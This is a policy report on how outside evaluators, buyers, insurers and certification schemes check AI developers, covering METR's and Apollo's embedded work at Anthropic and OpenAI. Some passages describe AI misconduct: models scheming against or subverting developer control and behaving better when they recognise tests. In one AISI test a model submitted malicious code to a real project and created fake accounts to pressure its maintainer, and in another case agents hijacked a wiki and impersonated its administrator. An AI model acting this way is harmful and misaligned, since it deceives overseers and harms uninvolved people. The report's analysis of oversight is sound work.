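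The lessons from how both mandates handled unfavourable findings are easier to apply to frontier AI. In New York, publishing such findings could expose an employer to lawsuits, so some employers apparently did not publish their audits. A frontier developer would have the same motive to withhold or heavily redact a report about a dangerous model. A law could reduce the harm by having the auditor send the full report directly to the authority, as the FRONTIER Act would require of IVOs. It could also require the auditor to reach a conclusion on every duty, or explain what evidence was missing, even while the authority is investigating.

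## What outside evaluation of frontier developers has shown

AI safety specialists have evaluated frontier models for several years, mostly by agreement with the developers. METR, the non-profit whose staff now work inside Anthropic, studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. Apollo Research tests whether models secretly work against their developers. The UK government funds the AI Security Institute (AISI) to test models. All three need the developer's consent to examine an unreleased model, so the developer strongly influences how much time they get, what they see and what they can publish.

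### A short time with a finished model

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). But OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside testers of its o3 model received early versions as well as release candidates. The testers included METR, Apollo and the British and American government institutes.

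Outside evaluators have sometimes had little time to test models. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR had limited time to evaluate o3 and the related model o4-mini, and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. Hurried tests tend to understate danger, because evaluators who haven't found out how to get a model to do something may conclude that it can't.

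Confidentiality terms could also be strict. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had good access, including to the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its public post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers could discount the findings, but they could not know whether OpenAI had asked for changes.

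Even a long test of a finished model misses some risks. Apollo points out that a dangerous model could do harm inside the company months before release, and that the risk depends heavily on company procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every use of the model. Models also increasingly recognise tests and may behave better in them.

METR has tried to fill some of these gaps by reviewing the reasoning in Anthropic's risk reports. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR noted that this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to be informative. In its original review, METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it published that judgement in May (METR, 2026).

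### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced in October that METR had begun to receive this access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that METR had sent six people and that Anthropic could not veto what they published. However, Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings, and it provides equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

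METR's team is much smaller than the teams of resident bank examiners to which Anthropic has compared it. Its first assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied Anthropic's internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free.

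METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. An outsider relying on public information could hardly have made this estimate, which is directly relevant to how quickly governments may have to respond.

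But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers advance faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions and say how far they depended on redacted material. It also listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is more candid than a silent redaction, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement. That is a loss because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert might have chosen a different one.

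In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but, unlike Anthropic, thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, then asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Anthropic declined on 4 December 2026, saying that publication could help its competitors. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that this was no reason to refuse a confidential copy, and asked for one within a week.

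Byrne's argument is stronger, provided that his committee can keep the report secure. Commercial secrecy often justifies withholding a document from competitors, but much less often from a legislature. Under a voluntary arrangement, though, Anthropic decides who sees the report. The FRONTIER Act would avoid such disputes, at least for the US government, because the IVO would send its full report directly to the Under Secretary.

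Anthropic also works with other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has reasons beyond the fee to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

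### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly promised "employee level" access. That November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work with the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's promise.

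Each organisation has a different job:

- Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It may also test OpenAI's monitoring again.
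- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks examining the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and other bad behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers to monitor and correct training.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. He also relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well be useful, but it is hard to count as an outside check on OpenAI.

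Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI pays for computing. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

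| | METR at Anthropic | The pilots at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Like an employee's | Set separately for each project |
| **Veto over the report** | None | No general veto, but Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| **Redactions** | Anthropic can require them for some non-public information | OpenAI can ask for them to protect confidential information |
| **Right to discuss redactions** | METR can say whether they affect its findings | Transluce and Apollo can say how they affect their conclusions |
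| **Delays** | METR published its first assessment a week after finishing | OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication |

The most serious restriction covers internal-only models, which OpenAI uses but has not released. Transluce will examine at least one. If it finds that the model deceives its users, it can tell OpenAI and the board's committee, which will receive the full findings, but it can't disclose this to the public or a regulator in its report. Yet the risk from unreleased models is one of the main reasons for placing evaluators inside a company.

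Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from careless or mistaken remarks, but it also means that a truthful warning from an engineer may never appear in the report. Apollo can still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo also says OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

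Some outside evaluation has already led to changes. METR's *Updates* record that METR found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring in October 2026. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company then widened that monitoring. OpenAI had its own interest in fixing these gaps, so this is weak evidence of how it would treat a finding that threatened a profitable release.

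### Three dismissals

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were connected to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

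The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

An outsider cannot settle the matter without seeing the messages and the rules. The two accounts may overlap, since a researcher could break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator. Either way, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious. An engineer who is unsure what the rules allow will probably tell an evaluator less, and the evaluator will not know what it has missed. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the terms of the new pilots unacceptable.

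A public authority could reduce the problem by requiring a written list of what employees may tell an assessor and by protecting employees who keep to it. It could also let employees contact the assessor without going through a manager. Real secrets would remain protected, because the assessor is bound by confidentiality too.

### A test that reached a real project

Assessors can also cause harm. In July 2026, while AISI was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

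AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking and given it internet access. Each choice is defensible, because testing without safeguards shows what a criminal could do after getting round them, and a test cut off from the internet may be unrealistic. But together they exposed someone who had never agreed to take part in the test.

AISI later replayed the scenario, and *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Assessors therefore cannot rely on instructions to keep a test within bounds. They need technical barriers between the model and outside systems, and someone watching who can stop the test.

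Developers have had similar failures. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and impersonated its administrator. Moody says OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public. A rule for dangerous tests should therefore cover both developers and assessors, and require them to tell the people affected promptly. Since AISI is part of the government, someone else would have to enforce the rule against it.

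Assessors are also a target for thieves, who might find it easier to steal a developer's secrets from a small non-profit than from the developer. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March 2026 and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers testing an unreleased model know which model it is, and they refer to it by a code name. The risk of theft gives developers some reason to limit what assessors take away, but it is a better reason to make assessors work on the developer's premises than to withhold evidence from them.

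### What developers want from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, says that outside assessment can complement a developer's internal safety work but does not replace it. It describes three uses for such assessment.

Outside assessors can help a developer in three ways. First, they can confirm the developer's own work. They might repeat a test in which a model fell just short of a dangerous capability, or check whether a biology quiz measures the ability to make a weapon. They might also examine the whole argument from test results to the decision to release, as METR did with Anthropic's risk reports. Second, they can try different methods, such as attacking the safeguards in ways the developer did not think of. Third, they can lend the developer expertise or staff that it lacks.

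Only the first two are checks on the developer. In the third, the assessor works more like a contractor, and a company could truthfully announce that it uses outside experts even if nobody has questioned its conclusions. A law that requires "third-party assessment" should therefore specify which kind.

The industry is right that outsiders cannot replace internal teams, which know the systems better and work on them every day. It is also right that assessors' results are hard to compare because they have few common technical standards. But the Forum also suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, and developers usually judge that distance by their own tests. If those tests understate what a model can do, the developer will also conclude that the model needs less outside checking. A public authority could avoid this problem by having an outsider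 check at least some of the models that the developer considers safe.

### How much reaches the public

Evaluators have begun to standardise how they report their working conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations but lets evaluators choose their own tests. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot, and has separately promised to publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

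If two evaluators both report no sign of deception, but one read the model's raw reasoning and the other saw only its final answers, the first result is much stronger. Readers can tell the difference only if both evaluators disclose their access. However, AEF-1 is voluntary. If a developer refuses decent terms, an evaluator can decline the work or accept worse terms and disclose them, and the public may learn little either way.

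Outsiders cannot work out what share of assessments is published, because developers do not have to register the ones they commission. METR's list of updates, which gives only a partial count, shows ten reviews or tests between October 2025 and early November 2026, each covering one company's models, risk reports or monitoring. Seven concerned Anthropic and three OpenAI. The list omits METR's separate assessment of Anthropic's research, which would bring Anthropic's total to eight.

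Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, which gave METR a rare view across several developers. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, which could include only the non-public facts that the companies approved.

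Other results appear in system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists one for GPT-5.6, which Apollo tested for deception and sabotage. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to judge what is relevant.

### Access that the developer can end

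Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. In an earlier clarification, METR said that it never meant to claim to be an auditor or to provide meaningful oversight.

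METR is more financially independent. It is funded mainly by donations, and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. In August 2026, it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. A developer therefore cannot punish it by withholding a fee. But METR needs access to unreleased models for much of its work, and it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it studies. In the honesty condition, access therefore replaces future profit as what an assessor could lose by reporting bad news.

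So far, METR has kept its access to Anthropic despite criticising the company. In May 2026 METR published its finding that Anthropic's risk report did not support its conclusion, and by August METR staff were working inside the company. X, by contrast, replaced the auditor that had criticised it most. Anthropic may value METR's credibility, which would suffer if METR never found fault. But METR's criticism also did Anthropic fairly little harm. The arrangement would face a much harder test if METR found a new model too dangerous to release, which could cost the company billions.

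These results are also weak evidence about other developers. A company that expects an embarrassing report can decline to invite evaluators, so the companies that do invite them are probably not typical. Even a favourable report may prove little if the company has promised nothing precise. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies rarely make standardised safety claims that can be clearly confirmed or refuted, and that the science of measuring the risk of losing control is still immature. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, would rather companies published more of the evidence itself.

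A public authority could make voluntary access more dependable, without taking over the evaluations, by requiring a developer to give several months' notice before it ends an assessor's access and to explain its reasons to the authority. The assessor could use the notice period to finish its work and send the authority a full report. A developer could still end a critical assessor's access, but the authority would already have the assessor's report.

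## Deployers, insurers and the supply of qualified assessors

Although a developer can end an assessor's access, its customers can press it to accept assessment by threatening to end their contracts. If hospitals bought only triage tools that had passed a thorough outside assessment, tool makers would pay for assessments even if no law required them. Partly for this reason, *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) recommends that policymakers encourage deployers to rely on assessments. But a developer may not need any one customer enough to accept that customer's conditions, and there may be too few capable assessors to hire.

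### How a hospital can put pressure on its supplier

Before choosing a triage tool, the hospital can rule out suppliers that have had no outside assessment. It can also test the competing tools on its own past cases, which the suppliers have never seen.

The contract can then include warranties, which are promises about the product that entitle the buyer to compensation if they are false. A warranty that the tool will miss no more than 3% of emergencies on an agreed set of cases is useful because the hospital can prove a breach, whereas one that promises "industry-standard accuracy" is of little use if the industry has no standard. The hospital can also ask for an audit right, which lets it or its assessor inspect the supplier's test records.

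Once the tool is running, the hospital can report incidents, but it may see too few to notice a pattern. If the tool makes a dangerous error once in 20,000 uses, a hospital that uses it 50,000 times a year will see two or three cases and may attribute them to chance. Forty such hospitals that pooled their reports would see about 100.

The hospital's last resort is to switch to another supplier. Suppose switching would cost $500,000 in new software connections and staff training, while the current tool's faults cost the hospital $100,000 a year. The hospital would need five years to recover the cost of switching, even if the new tool had no faults. The supplier can make the same calculation, so it has little reason to fear a threat to leave.

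Suing the tool maker may not help the hospital much either, because software contracts commonly limit the seller's liability to about a year's fees. Suppose the hospital pays $200,000 a year for the tool and owes an injured patient $5 million. Under such a limit, it can recover at most about 4% of that from the tool maker. The tool maker's contract with the model company may contain a similar limit. Most of the loss stays with the hospital, which had the least influence over how the tool works.

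Small buyers have rarely managed to change such terms. European companies complain of "take it or leave it" contracts with model developers, and New York employers struggled to get the data they needed for bias audits from the companies that made their hiring tools. A very large buyer should have more success, and the US government has recently tried to change the terms it is offered.

### What the US government asks of its suppliers

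The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how federal agencies spend money, set the general policy in April 2025. It wants agencies to track how well AI systems perform and avoid becoming locked in to one supplier, according to the OECD's summary, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2026).

The detailed terms come from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use. Its new clause covers purchases of chatbots, AI agents and other products built on large language models, if the products handle government data. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026, though GSA still has to go through formal rulemaking. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*,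 the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, so a supplier cannot use its standard terms to undo what it agreed to in the contract.

The table lists the parts that help an agency check its supplier. Several come from *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post that recommends the clause as a model for private buyers.

| What the agency gets | What limits it |
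|---|---|
| It can run its own automated tests on the system its staff use | The supplier must make only "best efforts" to provide the testing tools |
| It hears within seven days of changes that weaken safeguards or make answers worse | The seven days start when the supplier identifies the change, which may already be in use |
| It can try a new model alongside the old one, for 30 days for a major version or 15 for a minor one | The supplier must make only "reasonable efforts" to arrange this |
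| It hears within 72 hours if the supplier materially breaks the clause | The supplier is the first to judge what is material |
| It can suspend use of the model at any time | It has to manage without the model or find another |
| It can recover the cost of removing the system if it ends the contract because of the supplier's failings | The supplier pays at most 25% of the value of the affected order |

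The right to test is the most valuable of these. The agency chooses the questions and tests the product as its staff use it, so the supplier cannot offer a specially prepared version. A hospital would benefit from the same right. But as Zava points out, the right is little use to a buyer with no test cases and nobody to run them.

The government's bargaining power also weakens when the supplier rents its model from another company. *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of contractors, objects that companies building on other people's models cannot control what the model developers do. The association has an interest in lighter duties, but the objection is fair, and GSA partly accepted it. If another company decides to retire the model, the supplier only has to pass on the news within five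 business days and do its best to provide the replacement.

The time that leaves for testing depends on how much notice the model company gives. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told customers it would retire one of its models on 30 November. A supplier that took the full five business days to pass this on would still have left an agency more than seven weeks to test a replacement. Zava also notes that OpenAI planned to shut down its evaluation tool the same day, so a buyer relying on it would have had to rebuild its tests during those weeks.

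Even this buyer had to compromise on the clause. An early draft would have let the government use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes how GSA dropped this and added protections for contractors. The law firm PilieroMazza called the 30- and 15-day trial periods in the June draft far less burdensome than the earlier version. But the final clause removes a limit in the June draft, which let agencies suspend a model only until the supplier fixed its performance problems.

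Nobody can yet say whether the clause changes what developers do. By early December it had been mandatory for less than seven weeks.

### What a powerful buyer may want instead of safety

A buyer uses its power to get what it wants, which may have little to do with protecting the public. In early 2026, the US government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the order followed a dispute in which the Department of Defense reportedly insisted that Anthropic let it use the company's model for "all lawful purposes". This is the clearest recent case of a large deployer carrying out a threat to drop a frontier developer, and the deployer wanted fewer restrictions on the model's use.

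Federal rules on bias raise a similar worry. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 2026 to require compliance with the administration's "unbiased AI principles" in contracts for language models. Agencies must also give staff a way to report answers that violate those principles. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it, but agencies have begun to build it into their own rules, as the Department of Energy did in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026).

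GSA removed most references to these principles from its final clause, but the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the phrase could let officials refuse to work with a company whose content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought the final wording left less room for such political use than the drafts. The clause was only days old, so both were predicting how officials would behave.

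The memo is also a weak check on suppliers. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its light scrutiny of existing contracts. According to *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (Federal News Network, 2025), OMB also told agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). This second limit does less harm than it may seem to, because most agencies could do little with the weights and would learn more from running their own tests.

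Government contracts can therefore improve what developers tell their customers about changes and failures. They are a poor substitute for a safety law, because the terms change with the administration and cover only what the government buys. A developer could meet every condition for its federal customers while selling hospitals a less carefully monitored version of the same model.

### Insurers exclude AI or test it first

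Insurers can also put pressure on developers, even where no law makes insurance compulsory, because a hospital that cannot insure a triage tool may not buy it. So far, many insurers have tried to avoid covering AI risks. In 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude claims involving AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offered optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026.

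These steps show that insurers want to be able to refuse AI claims, but not how many customers have lost cover. An exclusion also treats careful and careless deployers alike. The hospital's insurer will not pay for the tool's mistakes even if the hospital chose a well-tested tool. The hospital does have more reason to be careful, since it now bears the whole loss, but it may be unable to compensate an injured patient.

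A few insurers have started selling dedicated AI policies instead, and these do use assessments. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering cover through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025. It first assesses how well an AI product works, and the policy can pay out if performance later falls well below that level. For example, if Armilla found that a chatbot answered 95% of questions correctly, a fall to 85% could lead to a claim. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links insurance to an audit against a standard it developed itself.

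In this kind of policy, the insurer uses the assessment to decide whether to offer cover and to define what counts as a failure. The insurer wants an honest figure because it is more likely to pay out if the assessment overstates the chatbot's accuracy. It also learns of a bad assessment sooner than it would with cover against rare disasters, because a fall in accuracy shows up within weeks.

If insurers published how much a good assessment lowers premiums, hospitals and developers could see what an assessment was worth to them. A discount would also be better evidence of insurers' confidence in assessments than their statements are, because insurers would lose money if that confidence were misplaced.

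### Counting Britain's assessors

Buyers, insurers and the law can all create demand for assessors. The UK government has made one of the few attempts to measure the supply. It counted 524 companies in Britain's market for "AI assurance", its broad term for services and tools that measure whether AI is trustworthy. They employed about 12,500 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024.

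These figures overstate the supply of assessors. Independent third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market. The average company has about 24 people, and the total does not show how many of those employed could examine a medical tool, let alone a frontier model. The government also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves cause harm.

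The government thinks the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes the barriers to AI adoption. To get there, it would have to grow about 30% a year for eleven years. If staff numbers grew at the same rate, the industry would need more than 230,000 people. Better software might reduce that number, but assessment firms already report trouble finding staff who understand machine learning, law and risk management.

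Training is part of the difficulty. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found that firms mostly train AI auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. A small firm may hesitate to spend months training someone a larger firm can hire away.

### Why Britain chose to certify people

The government considered improving the quality of assessments by certifying individual assessors, the methods they use, or the firms they work for. It chose to start with individuals.

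Certifying methods would make assessments more consistent, but the government thought it was too early to do so. Assessors often combine several methods to suit the client, and experts still disagree about which are best. An official mark might make people think they agree, and an assessor with a certified method would find it harder to adopt a better one. Cost is another objection. Certification under the Common Criteria, an older cybersecurity scheme, took six months to a year on average, and many firms decided it was too expensive.

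Accrediting firms presents a similar problem, because few technical standards exist for judging them. The firms also do such different work that one set of requirements would hardly fit them all.

An individual's knowledge is easier to test while assessment methods are changing, and it remains useful when they do. The government therefore planned a consortium that would use its first year to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills assessors need and list the information they need from clients. A register or certificate for professionals could follow, perhaps starting with auditors. The government separately promised £11 million to develop new assessment methods.

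This order is sensible, since nobody can examine candidates before deciding what they should know. Certifying people also helps meet the honesty condition. At Enron's auditor, the partners who approved the accounts bore only a small part of the firm's losses. An assessor who could be struck off a professional register would have something of their own to lose, even if the firm survived.

But the plan leaves client-pays in place, and a voluntary register would not stop a client from hiring somebody who is not on it.

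### What assessors think of professional certification

Groves and colleagues, from the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain and the Center for Democracy and Technology in the US, interviewed 15 people who assess AI, write standards or train assessors. The interviews record their opinions but cannot show whether certified assessors do better work. Some interviewees might also gain from a certification scheme.

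They largely agreed that an assessor needs technical knowledge, familiarity with the law and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each and about who should issue certificates. Several supported common technical standards because clients and assessors would then know what an assessment covers. Others said standards often narrow the work in practice. An assessor who must complete a checklist may have no time left for problems it omits, as happened with many audits of online platforms.

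Groves and colleagues recommend certificates with separate tracks, so that someone qualified to assess lending software would not automatically be qualified to assess a social media platform. This would help the hospital, which needs an assessor who understands emergency medicine as well as AI. Separate tracks would also make the shortage easier to see, since a country with 500 certified assessors might have only six qualified to assess medical tools.

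Their definitions are stricter than the international standard's. They call an assessment third-party only if the assessor has no contract with the company it examines. By that test, an assessor that the tool maker hires is a second party, however well qualified. A government that counts "third-party assessors" should decide which definition to use, because the stricter one would exclude most assessors in a market where clients pay for their own assessments.

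### A method tried on two systems

One way to make scarce expertise go further is to give assessors a method they can follow. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, built one at Carnegie Mellon University. The assessor works through these steps:

- Find the people who commissioned, designed, built, installed and use the system, and the people it affects.
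- Interview them about each stage of the project, from the decision to use AI to the monitoring of results.
- Collect the data, computer code, models and documents.
- Grade both the process and the results at each stage, from "lagging" to "industry-leading".
- Give the whole system one of four overall grades and recommend improvements.

The lowest overall grade means that the assessor did not get enough access to judge. This is useful because a company that withholds its records gets a bad grade instead of an incomplete report that it can present as a clean one.

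The researchers tried the method on two real systems. They interviewed four people at a large private company that used one to label business documents, and seven at a public agency that used the other to help allocate housing. The interviews found that the company had built its tool partly because managers wanted to be seen using AI, and one designer called it "something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an employee who would use the tool had wanted to know how it affected people in need of housing, but had no way to find out.

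These cases also cast doubt on how well deployers can discipline developers. An organisation that adopts AI to look modern is unlikely to ask for a thorough assessment, and one that cannot see the results of its own system has little basis for complaining to the supplier.

The trial was a limited test of the method. The researchers applied it themselves, so they did not find out whether another assessor would reach the same grades. They had also used the first system to develop the method, and the company had already shut that system down. The assessment of results went largely untested because they did not collect the data, performance records or documents that the method calls for. They also did not interview the people seeking housing. One housing worker said the questions were so far from their usual way of thinking that they doubted their answers had helped.

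Kim and colleagues also asked two experts at large financial companies about the method. Both expected it to be useful and easy for professionals to learn, but neither had tried it on a system of their own. The researchers acknowledge that they would need to follow organisations for several years to learn whether the method improves AI systems. Even so, it has been tested more than most tools for responsible AI. Earlier research found that about two-thirds of such tools came with no evidence that they were usable or effective.

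### How a shortage weakens independence rules

Independence rules work by excluding assessors, so they need a large enough pool. Suppose an authority has licensed 12 assessors and wants to assign one at random to a frontier developer. Only five can test for biological risks. Two of those five have a conflict of interest because they advised the developer in the past year, and a rotation rule excludes a third, which did last year's assessment. If one of the remaining two is busy, the random draw has only one possible result, and nobody is left to do a back-check.

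The authority then has three poor choices. It can waive the rules, license less capable assessors, or let the developer go without an assessment for now. The EU's code of practice already allows the third if a developer has searched for qualified evaluators but could not appoint any.

A developer could also shrink the pool on purpose by giving small consulting contracts to the assessors it fears most, which would disqualify them from assessing it for a year. An authority could prevent this by having assessors register in advance and refuse consulting work from any developer they might be assigned to. But the assessors would need enough income from assessments to replace the lost consulting income, and New York's auditors said consulting paid better.

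Waiting periods have a similar drawback. Many people who know how to test a frontier model learned it at a developer. A rule that bars them from assessing their former employer for a year excludes some of the best-informed assessors, and a rule that bars assessors from joining a developer afterwards may discourage people from becoming assessors. Both rules reduce real conflicts of interest, but the loss of expertise is greater when there are few qualified assessors.

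A shortage of assessors can also make them more willing to report bad news. If a dozen makers of hiring tools are waiting for the same assessor, it can replace a lost client within days, so it loses little by reporting honestly, and *R* in the honesty condition is small. This protection disappears when clients are also scarce, as they are at the frontier, where an assessor that loses one developer may have nowhere else to use its skills.

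Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, gave an example of this in Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). She said evaluators had told her that "we have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Her second-hand account describes the pressure that the theory predicts, but it does not show that any evaluator changed a report.

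Training more assessors would make assignment and back-checks workable, but assessors would still be under pressure to please the developers who choose them. Five developers could replace an assessor more easily if they had twenty qualified assessors to choose from instead of three. An authority that pays to train assessors should therefore take the choice of assessor away from developers at the same time, before the new firms come to depend on being chosen.
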